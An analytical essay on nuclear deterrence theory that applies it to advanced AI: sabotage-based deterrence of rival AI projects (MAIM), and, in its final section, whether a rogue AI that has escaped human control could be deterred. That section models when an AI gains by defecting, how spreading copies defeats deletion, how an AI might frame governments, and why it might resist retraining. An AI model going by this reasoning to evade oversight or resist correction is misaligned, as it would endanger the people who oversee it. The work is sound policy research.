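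Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, so results depend on which cases a researcher picks. Superiority could matter a lot when one side might gain by firing first and hardly at all when the main danger is an accident, so an average over both kinds of crisis would describe neither. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* goes further and objects to treating such singular events as interchangeable data points. The objection has some force when there are only 20 crises, but anyone who rejects statistics altogether has to rely on a handful of famous cases, which can be chosen just as selectively.

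### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to a settlement that would have ended their rights in West Berlin. He had made a similar demand in 1958. At the time of the 1961 demand, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September it cut the estimate to 10 to 25, and some American officials began to think seriously about a first strike.

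Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked on a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet bomber and missile bases. But General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Kennedy in a briefing on the war plan that same month that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably strike the United States even if it attacked first. Kennedy was better placed to disarm the Soviet Union than any later president, but his generals still could not promise that the United States would escape retaliation.

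Supporters of superiority can argue that Khrushchev backed down because he knew how weak he was. He built the Berlin Wall in August, which kept East Germans in without touching Western rights, and on 17 October he dropped his deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the American forces surviving a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as large as the forces the Soviet Union could use in it. The speech came too late to explain Khrushchev's decision, but he already knew how few missiles he had.

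The case fits Jervis's argument at least as well. Khrushchev issued both ultimatums knowing that his nuclear forces were inferior. Kennedy publicly committed himself to West Berlin on 25 July, while he still had the higher estimate of Soviet missiles, so his resolve did not depend on discovering that he was far ahead. He also asked Congress for about $3.2 billion more for defence, mostly for conventional forces, but these were always unlikely to hold the city, and p for a Soviet attack would have been close to 1. If anything deterred an attack, it must therefore have been the risk of a larger war, and American superiority may have made Khrushchev more cautious about that risk.

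### Cuba, 1962

A year later, Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He later wrote that he wanted to protect the island from an American invasion and to even the balance of power. American superiority had therefore failed to deter the move and had helped provoke it.

At a White House meeting on 16 October, McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would change the strategic balance substantially, but he himself thought they would change it "not at all". Kennedy doubted it mattered whether a missile that hit an American city came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. But in a television interview that December, he said the missiles would have appeared to change the balance of power, and that "appearances contribute to reality". Jervis similarly claims that the nuclear balance can matter because people think it does.

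Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Twenty years later, McNamara and five other former officials wrote that the crisis had shown that nuclear superiority was insignificant, and they credited nearby American conventional forces. Paul Nitze, who also took part in the meetings, continued to think that American nuclear superiority had been important. The United States had the advantage in both nuclear forces and nearby conventional forces, and it arguably cared more than the Soviet Union did about missiles 90 miles from Florida, so the outcome cannot show which of these mattered.

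A researcher adding the Cuban missile crisis to a data set must also decide which side was the challenger. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat the United States as the challenger that made the Soviet Union back down. Beardsley suggests that the Soviet Union could instead be seen as the challenger, which coerced the United States into giving up its missiles in Turkey and guaranteeing Cuba's safety.

The Soviet Union also had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, some of which could have destroyed an invasion force on the beaches. The Americans did not know this, so the weapons did not affect Kennedy's estimate of his chances and could not deter him from invading.

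### How small arsenals have fared

No country has used nuclear weapons against a state with a small arsenal or tried to conquer such a state. This is some evidence for minimum deterrence, but conquest is rare anyway, and North Korea survived for more than 50 years before its first nuclear test.

China is a better test because it had serious disputes with both superpowers. In March 1969, when China had perhaps 50 warheads and the Soviet Union had thousands, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island. That summer, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to negotiate over the border. Soviet superiority did not prevent the ambush, but it may have helped persuade China to negotiate. China's small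 arsenal may also have helped prevent a Soviet attack on its nuclear sites.

In 1979 China invaded Vietnam, which had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union three months earlier. The Soviet Union did not intervene with its own troops. Its enormous nuclear advantage had failed to protect an ally from a state with a small arsenal, which counts against the view that superiority makes extended deterrence reliable.

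China's force was less useful for its aims outside its borders. When China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and the United States still sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China could not deny the American navy access, and its threat of nuclear punishment over a show of force was hardly believable.

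Pakistan's record is similar. In Gavin's roundtable, Nina Tannenwald describes a dispute over whether nuclear weapons have encouraged Pakistan to provoke India over Kashmir, and notes that others point to Pakistan's complete failure to take the territory. In May 2025, India struck targets well inside Pakistan, including air bases, and the two countries stopped fighting after four days. Pakistan's arsenal has not prevented limited attacks. But Sechser and Fuhrmann think a full invasion is unlikely, because India would have to take a nuclear threat seriously if its troops were marching on Islamabad.

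A much larger arsenal would not necessarily have done better against limited attacks. Russia has more than 4,000 warheads in its military stockpile, including many short-range ones, but Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held some of it for months. Small arsenals may be more vulnerable to a disarming strike, but no state has tried one, so we cannot tell from the record how dangerous that weakness is.

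### Governments that keep competing

Critics argue that the behaviour of nuclear-armed governments refutes Jervis's theory, because they would have stopped at a survivable force if it were enough. Tannenwald notes that the superpowers instead built huge arsenals and missile defences and planned for limited nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed states still pay for large conventional forces. She cites the political scientist Stephen Walt's observation that nobody in power seems to think a nuclear deterrent is enough to protect the country.

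Jervis replied that leaders can be wrong, and he blamed conventionalization, the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons as if they were conventional ones. But some officials may not have made that mistake. Tannenwald reports that people who helped write the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review privately doubted that a limited nuclear war was possible. Officials who ask for forces they don't believe in may be trying to reassure an ally or satisfy Congress, and the forces may do that quite well.

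The reply also makes one part of the theory very hard to test. If the side with more warheads loses a crisis, that can be taken to show that superiority does not matter, while a win can be explained by both sides' belief that it does. Either result fits the theory unless someone can establish what the leaders believed without looking at who won. The Berlin crisis allows a rough test, because American estimates of Soviet missiles fell sharply in the middle of it. If belief in superiority had been driving American policy, Kennedy should have been noticeably firmer after September than in July, and it is hard to see that he was.

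Evidence could show other parts of the theory to be wrong. A successful disarming strike on a large, alert arsenal, or a reliable calculation that one would work, would refute the claim that a superpower cannot escape retaliation. A deliberate all-out war between two states that could both retaliate would be strong evidence against the claim that mutual vulnerability keeps the peace. Neither has happened. Tannenwald regards the absence of nuclear war as the theory's main success, but Gray could also count it as support for his view, since the United States had plans and weapons for striking Soviet nuclear forces throughout the Cold War.

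Governments kept competing, so the theory plainly failed as a prediction. Britain and France came closer to following its advice, with a few hundred warheads each and no serious attempt to disarm the Soviet Union, but they also had an American guarantee and less money. But a government's decision to compete does not show that competing made it safer. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, grants the critics' main premise, that the nuclear balance matters militarily and a state might escape the stalemate. Even so, greater nuclear capabilities unambiguously improve security in his model only under narrow conditions. He concludes that the United States may have been misguided to seek superiority even if the stalemate was less stable than Jervis thought.

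## Deterring a state that is developing advanced AI

During the Cold War, a superpower could hope to escape nuclear retaliation only by building more and better missiles, sensors and interceptors than its opponent, and neither managed it. A government with a large lead in AI might get further by having AI systems research these technologies. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, might follow soon after.

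Many people believe that whoever first controls advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a slight lead would be enough and point out that a rival could steal the leader's models. But a government that holds this belief still has reason to stop a rival's project, and it needs a threat that would do so.

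### A threat to sabotage the project

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Each power would therefore sabotage such a project, and each would hold back from its own because it expected the others to sabotage it. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, and they want governments to maintain it deliberately.

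*Superintelligence Strategy* urges governments above all to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if research became only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Spies could look for signs of this in developers' messages and phones. Governments might later agree to inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

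The threatened response rises in steps. The last column below applies Snyder's distinction between denial and punishment.

| Step | Examples | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Shows what to attack |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code | Denial |
| Physical strikes | Missiles against data centres or their power plants | Denial, with some punishment |
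| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to things unrelated to AI | Mostly punishment |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build large data centres far from cities.

Most of MAIM works more like counterforce than like mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. It depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI project, whereas Jervis's kind of deterrence requires that neither side can destroy the other's weapons. Hiding a missile submarine makes a nuclear crisis safer, but burying a data centre under a mountain would make a crisis over AI more dangerous, because rivals would see that they might soon be unable to stop the work inside. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as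 the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI is a research group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence.

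| Condition | MIRI's doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Automation increases gradually, with no obvious point at which to object |
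| It is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably delays a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Open attacks risk a wider war |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | A delay is a small cost beside the prospect of world dominance |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take risks it would normally refuse |

The conditions about ability and cost are the most serious problem because they concern whether sabotage works. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a version saved before the damage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI cites, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects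 but did not stop them.

Delaying the leader narrows the gap only if the lagging state suffers a smaller delay in return. If the leader is ten months ahead and each side delays the other by six months, the leader is still ten months ahead. Both sides would gain six months for negotiation or safety research, which may be valuable.

Denial also has to be very reliable when the prize is this large. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a government that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a government may as well try. Suppose that dominance is worth 10,000 and the project costs 100. If failure brings no further punishment, the project is worth attempting whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%. Even if sabotage cut that chance from 50% to 5%, the expected benefit would be 500, five times the project's cost.

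This calculation may be too pessimistic about deterrence. MIRI acknowledges that leaders often dislike large gambles even when the average outcome is good. They may also value the prize less if they think they could lose control of the system. A government that expects every rival's project to fail too has less to fear from waiting.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. The threat of sabotage would push it towards less risky methods and make it divert money from research to protection. If it still fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions. The point about spending is fair, but the evidence would be weaker than they suggest, because a government that merely feared sabotage would also want to protect its data centres.

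### Red lines and hidden attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But a nationwide power cut would be sudden and obvious, while a company that automates slightly more of its research each month may never do anything that looks very different from the month before.

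This resembles the attacker that seizes a territory in ten pieces, and here MAIM has an advantage over nuclear threats. No government would start a nuclear war over a small piece of land, but it might well answer a small step towards automated research with a small cyberattack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that such attacks can themselves show the other side where the limits are. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

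Inspections would help with monitoring, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses the line, yet they need the inspections to know whether it has. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else unless its rival accepted inspectors, but that threat would be punishment, and more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful because they think both sides would prefer inspections to an all-out race in which neither could see what the other was doing.

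They also argue that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since it stops a project in advance rather than retaliating. This is true of denial, because sabotage ruins a training run whoever does it, but only partly true of deterrence. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide, but a developer that blames a software bug will fix the bug and try again. To be deterred, its government must at least suspect that someone will keep interfering.

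### How likely the threats are to work

Delaney broke the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it, and put a rough probability on each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (about 60%).
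- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25% chance that everything happens as MAIM predicts. They also imply a 42% chance that China makes attacks that delay the project, and about a 17% chance that it does so and the United States still refuses to back down. That is about two such refusals for every three cases in which the threats work. Refusal need not mean war, since the United States might move its work to protected sites.

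Delaney lists reasons that could change each estimate. China might have little need to attack if it expects to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and it might fear American retaliation. On the other hand, he doubts that an American promise not to overthrow the Chinese government would bind the United States once nobody could enforce it. Americans also care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China could offer to limit its own programme.

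The step from cyberattacks to physical strikes is especially dangerous. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missiles that could hit the American mainland and that Americans would know were not nuclear, so a missile fired at a data centre there could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think governments might face this step sooner than MAIM's supporters hope. If AI systems become good at finding and repairing software weaknesses, covert sabotage may stop working, and missiles may be the only threat left. They also expect large data centres to become less essential eventually, as algorithms and chips improve and training is spread over many sites, so they think deterrence could slow progress but not stop it permanently.

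### Why the threat has to come early

A state can wait until after a nuclear attack to retaliate, because its retaliatory force survives the attack. A threat to punish a rival for building superintelligence may become impossible to carry out once the system is finished, because the rival could use it to find the threatening state's submarines or disable its command network.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose the project still costs 100 and is worth 10,000 if it succeeds, and general war would cost the racing government another 10,000. The table gives the chance of punishment, q, above which the government would hold back.

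| Chance that the project succeeds | Retaliation still possible after success | Success disarms the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 49% | 98% |
| 80% | 79% | No threat is enough |

In the last column, a state can punish only projects that fail, and few governments would start a war over a failed project. Punishment alone is therefore close to useless against a project that is likely to succeed. It becomes useful again if sabotage makes success unlikely, so a state that fears being disarmed needs denial much more than Jervis's superpowers did.

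Such a state could threaten nuclear war earlier, while its weapons still worked. But carrying out the threat would mean starting a nuclear war over a project that had not yet harmed anyone, so its rival might reasonably think it was bluffing. The threatening state is more likely to consider sabotage or a limited attack before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare these options with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. They warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

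Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for such thinking. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not attack.

A rival that acts early must act on poor evidence. Suppose that one in 20 suspect projects would lead to dominance if left alone, and that near the end a rival can narrow the suspects until one in two would. To stop one dangerous project, it must attack about 20 projects early or two late. If each attack carries a 2% risk of war, the total risk is about 33% for attacking early and 4% for attacking late. Waiting looks far better if there is still time to attack. MIRI thinks there would not be, and that waiting until AI systems are already doing the research leaves almost no margin for error.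 It also cites the view that a recursion could go too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to see than a model's abilities, and a government would not have to guess which projects were dangerous. But the government would have to give up or delay many benefits of advanced AI, and its rivals would have to agree to do the same or be forced to.

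*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. In a crisis, a government that wrongly believed a rival could soon disarm it would have the same reason to fire first as one that was right.

### Whether nuclear arsenals would still deter

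These dangers would be much smaller if existing nuclear weapons could still deter a state with a large lead in AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, but that if AGI undermines deterrence, it threatens international security whoever wins.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. They considered what AI would have to do to each part of a nuclear force to undermine deterrence.

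| Obstacle | How AI might help an attacker | What the other side could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data, and direct underwater drones | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines, patrol close to home |
| Mobile missiles | Search satellite images and intercepted signals to shrink the area to bomb | Put netting over roads, build decoys, drive faster |
| Command networks | Break into them and delay orders | Keep separate back-up systems and give some orders in advance |
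| Missiles that survive | Tell warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors | Add decoys or deliver weapons by other routes |

The ocean is the hardest place to search. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack. The attacker would also have to destroy the mobile missiles at almost the same time. If a country had ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an AI-guided attack had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attack would have only about a one in three chance of destroying them all.

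An attacker could not fully test the plan. Trying malicious software on a real nuclear command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and might survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry letters in which the prime minister may have ordered their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Lalwani doubted that a president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

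Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, says AI could help a state hide its nuclear forces as much as it could help an opponent find them, for example by feeding false images into satellite systems or making underwater drones sound like missile submarines. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

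By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones to trail submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate weapons with smaller warheads might also reduce deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which he thinks would make leaders less reluctant to order one.

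Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research accounts for 28 to 48% of spending and administration for 21 or 22%. If AI made both free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80% of production costs, which include materials and manual work. Pimpale expects some savings there too, because most of the cost of components such as satellite sensors comes from design and testing.

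Even a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors might not be enough for missile defence. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it must stop costs $1 million. That cut would only make the two prices equal, and decoys would still favour the attacker. His illustration of a successful defence has interceptors at $100,000 each, a hundredfold cut.

The case for continued deterrence is stronger for now, but it depends on the lagging state having time to respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge that very fast improvement in AI could change their conclusion, and that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines unusually well for part of the Cold War. The lagging state in Pimpale's account could build more missiles, but if AI kept making the leader's weapons cheaper, each missile might cost the lagging state more than it cost the leader to counter.

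Nuclear weapons would protect only some of a state's interests. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a complete monopoly of power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state uses better drones or cyberweapons to subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A country with a secure arsenal could probably prevent its own conquest, but it might still lose a regional war or an important ally. It would have some reason to sabotage the leading state's AI project, though much less reason to risk a nuclear war over it. Governments that want to avoid nuclear war therefore have reason to keep each other's nuclear forces secure, even while they compete in AI.

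### Better defences instead of sabotage

A lagging state could also try to protect itself from what a rival's AI might help create. It could improve its cyber defences, detect engineered diseases sooner or launch more satellites than an enemy could destroy. These measures are also a form of denial and do not require attacking data centres, but denial works less reliably against new technology than against a tank army.

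Defences deter an attacker only if the attacker believes they will work, and high spending does not prove that they will. The United States spent heavily for years on BioWatch, a network for detecting airborne biological attacks, although its technology performed poorly. A realistic public test would be more convincing, but it might also show an attacker how to get past the defence. Such a test could therefore discourage most attackers while helping the most capable few, who may be the most dangerous.

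Attackers can also change methods, especially when the technology has many uses. Suppose an attacker could succeed with a cyberweapon 60% of the time, with drones 50% and with a biological weapon 40%. A defence that cut the cyberweapon's chance to 10% would lower the attacker's best chance only from 60% to 50%, because the attacker could switch to drones. Missile defence similarly encouraged the superpowers to develop multiple warheads and decoys during the Cold War. Defences against one kind of attack may even encourage a rival to develop more general AI, because a more general system can find more ways around them.

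## Deterring an AI system that acts for itself

A government that wins the race to advanced AI may be unable to control what it has built. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), uses "rogue AI" for a system that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. MAIM is meant to deter governments from building such a system, but it offers no way to deter the system itself.

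Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that anyone could deter an AI system that acts for itself. They work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to have the same incentives. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect once such an AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy. They write in a heading that deterrence "might not make sense" against such an AI, but go further in the text, where they write that the AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation".

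The second claim is too strong. An AI could have goals that no government would share and still prefer keeping its computers to losing them. A threat of punishment can work if people can identify the AI as the culprit and the AI perceives the threat, values something they can reach, and believes they will spare it if it complies. An AI might fail any of these conditions, but not every AI would fail them all.

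### What a threat has to assume

A capable AI could probably understand a threat. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that an AI unable to predict people's decisions would not expect anyone to shut it off, so people might easily shut it off. So the systems that are too simple to deter are often the ones that least need it. But a copy of a capable AI running on an isolated computer may never learn of the threat, and an AI indifferent to its own survival may understand the threat and ignore it. People who don't know an AI's goals can't tell whether it cares about surviving.

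A threat also cannot deter an AI that doesn't know about it, but keeping plans secret may help people defeat the AI. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the methods people would use to detect and counter it, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A government could announce that it can retaliate without explaining how, much as navies admit to having missile submarines but hide where they are.

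Identifying the attacker may be harder. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but Generous and colleagues expect AI to make some cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons very difficult to trace. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government could blame its own attack on a rogue AI, or an AI could frame a government. If nobody knows the AI's goals, investigators also can't use motive, one of their usual clues.

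Guilt is harder to assign when an AI system has many copies. If a million copies work in banks and hospitals, investigators may trace an attack to the system without learning how many copies took part. Salib and Goldstein think copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. This would justify holding all of them responsible, but it also means deleting one copy would hardly be a punishment. Deleting all of them would take the system away from everyone who depends on it.

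In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein writes that people might have little to threaten that would deter an AI. It may have no civilians, cities or territory, and biological weapons may not harm it. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so bombing them could kill many people. But it would still need computers and electricity. Goldstein also repeats the common argument that more power, autonomy and resources help with almost any goal, so people who know nothing else about an AI can guess that it would dislike losing its computers.

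Copies weaken even the threat of deletion because, like large numbers of mobile missiles, they are hard to eliminate completely. If people have an independent 99% chance of deleting each of 1,000 copies, their chance of deleting them all is less than one in 20,000, and a single surviving copy could start again. An AI whose goal is one irreversible act, such as publishing a secret, may not be deterred even if people would delete every copy afterwards.

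The remaining condition is that the opponent must expect better treatment for obeying, since otherwise a threat to punish defiance is useless. Human opponents usually meet this condition, so it is easy to overlook. The Soviet Union, for example, could expect to go on existing if it did not attack. An AI may have no such expectation, because the law treats it as its developer's property and the developer may delete or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein explain that a company whose goals overlap with its AI's by 40% would want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%.

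An AI's goals determine what counts as sparing it. An AI that cares only about some result in the world might accept deletion if another copy carried on pursuing that result, but it would resist retraining that gave every copy different goals. If people don't know its goals, they also have good reason not to promise it anything, because an AI that obeys today may be waiting until it is stronger.

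### When compliance pays

A small model, offered only as an illustration, puts these points together. It resembles the earlier calculation for a human attacker but limits how much the opponent can lose. The AI scores complete success as 1 and its own destruction as 0. Compliance is worth s, which lies between them. Let p be the AI's chance of success, and let q be the chance that humans can still destroy it after it succeeds. A failed attempt always ends in destruction. Defection pays when

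p(1 − q) > s

The formula has no term for harsher threats because failure already means destruction, so an AI that defects can never lose more than s, which is what it had to begin with. In the nuclear examples, the punishment could be ten times as large as the prize, so a small chance of it was enough to deter.

| Invented example | p | q | Value of defecting | Value of complying, s | Does it comply? |
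|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.2 | No |
| Harsher punishment for failure | 40% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.2 | No |
| Better defences | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Retaliatory force that survives defeat | 40% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Better treatment for compliance | 40% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The AI expects deletion whatever it does | 1% | 90% | 0.001 | 0 | No |

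The last row is close to what Salib and Goldstein expect under present law. They consider simply imposing legal duties on AIs and punishing violations, but reject the idea because an AI that already expects people to turn it off has nothing to fear from the law. They write that further sanctions "offer little marginal deterrence". The same row also supports much of what Generous and colleagues claim, but for a different reason. The AI in that row can perceive the threat and weigh the costs, but it defies the threat because people have offered it nothing for obeying.

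s depends both on what people offer and on whether the AI believes them. If compliance would be worth 0.6 if people kept their word, but the AI thinks there is a one-in-three chance that they will, s is 0.2. A low s makes the other two methods much harder. With s at 0.02, even an AI with a 10% chance of success would defect unless q were at least 80%.

These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the AI considers nothing worse than its own destruction. An AI devoted to preserving a particular forest might think it worse for people to cut down the forest than to delete the AI. Suppose people threaten to cut it down if the AI defects. The AI scores that outcome as −1 and expects them to carry out the threat half the time if they defeat it. At the starting point it has a 64% chance of defeat, so the threat lowers the value of defecting from 0.36 to 0.04, and the AI complies.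 Severe punishment would then work again, much as it does between nuclear powers.

But people would have to know the AI's goal, remain able to cut down the forest, and convince the AI that they would do so even after they had won. Cutting it down then would be pointless, and they might lose a forest they liked too. If AI systems can suffer, a government might instead threaten to make one suffer, but that would be cruel and might teach the AI to make similar threats against people. Such threats seem a poor basis for policy, though they show that the AI's values, rather than logic, limit what punishment can do.

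Other changes make deterrence harder. If the AI wants one irreversible event, destroying the AI afterwards doesn't reduce the value of its success. Then q no longer matters, and the AI does better by defecting whenever p exceeds s. If people don't notice a failed attempt, the AI can carry on as before. In the row with better defences, a 70% chance that a failure goes unnoticed raises the value of defecting from 0.09 to about 0.22, which is just enough to make the AI try. Better detection would restore deterrence here without a harsher punishment.

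The size of the AI's ambitions may matter most. An AI that wants enough computing power to finish one mathematical proof might value a modest allowance of it at 0.95 out of 1, and almost any threat would then deter it. An AI that wants to control as many computers as possible might value the same allowance at 0.0001. Until people can tell which kind of AI they have built, they can't know how much reassurance would be enough.

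### Retaliating after an AI has won

For q to be high, people would need some equivalent of a missile submarine to use against an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and on a global scale. He considers them as ways to fight an AI and expressly excludes deterrence and persuasion, but they give some idea of how high q might be.

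| Option | How it might stop the AI | Harm to people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the ground | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power lines | Loss of electricity and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings may protect the AI's computers |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can't spread or coordinate its copies | Disruption of finance, industry, traffic control and public safety | The AI may find other routes |
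| Releasing specialised AI programs | They use up the AI's computers or delete it | Loss of computers that people need, and possibly a second program out of control | They may be too weak to win |

The electromagnetic pulse is the most destructive of these. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may well have similar protection. The electricity grid is easier to damage, so the attack might badly weaken the people fighting the AI and leave the AI running on protected machines. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

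An internet shutdown would be less violent but hard to complete. Vermeer considers withdrawing the routes that networks announce to one another, and disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the top level of that naming system are headquartered in the United States, so the American government might be able to act quickly. But many networks keep local copies of the records, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would be even harder, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete it without using the internet to coordinate.

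Vermeer considers specialised AI programs relatively more promising but highly speculative. One type would copy itself everywhere and occupy the computers that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to find machines to steal. But restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win.

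Combining the options might work better. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, using all three would give a q of about 49%. Their chances are probably not independent, though, because an AI clever enough to survive one option is more likely to survive the others. The options could also interfere with each other, since hunter programs need working networks to spread. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and try to prevent the situation from arising.

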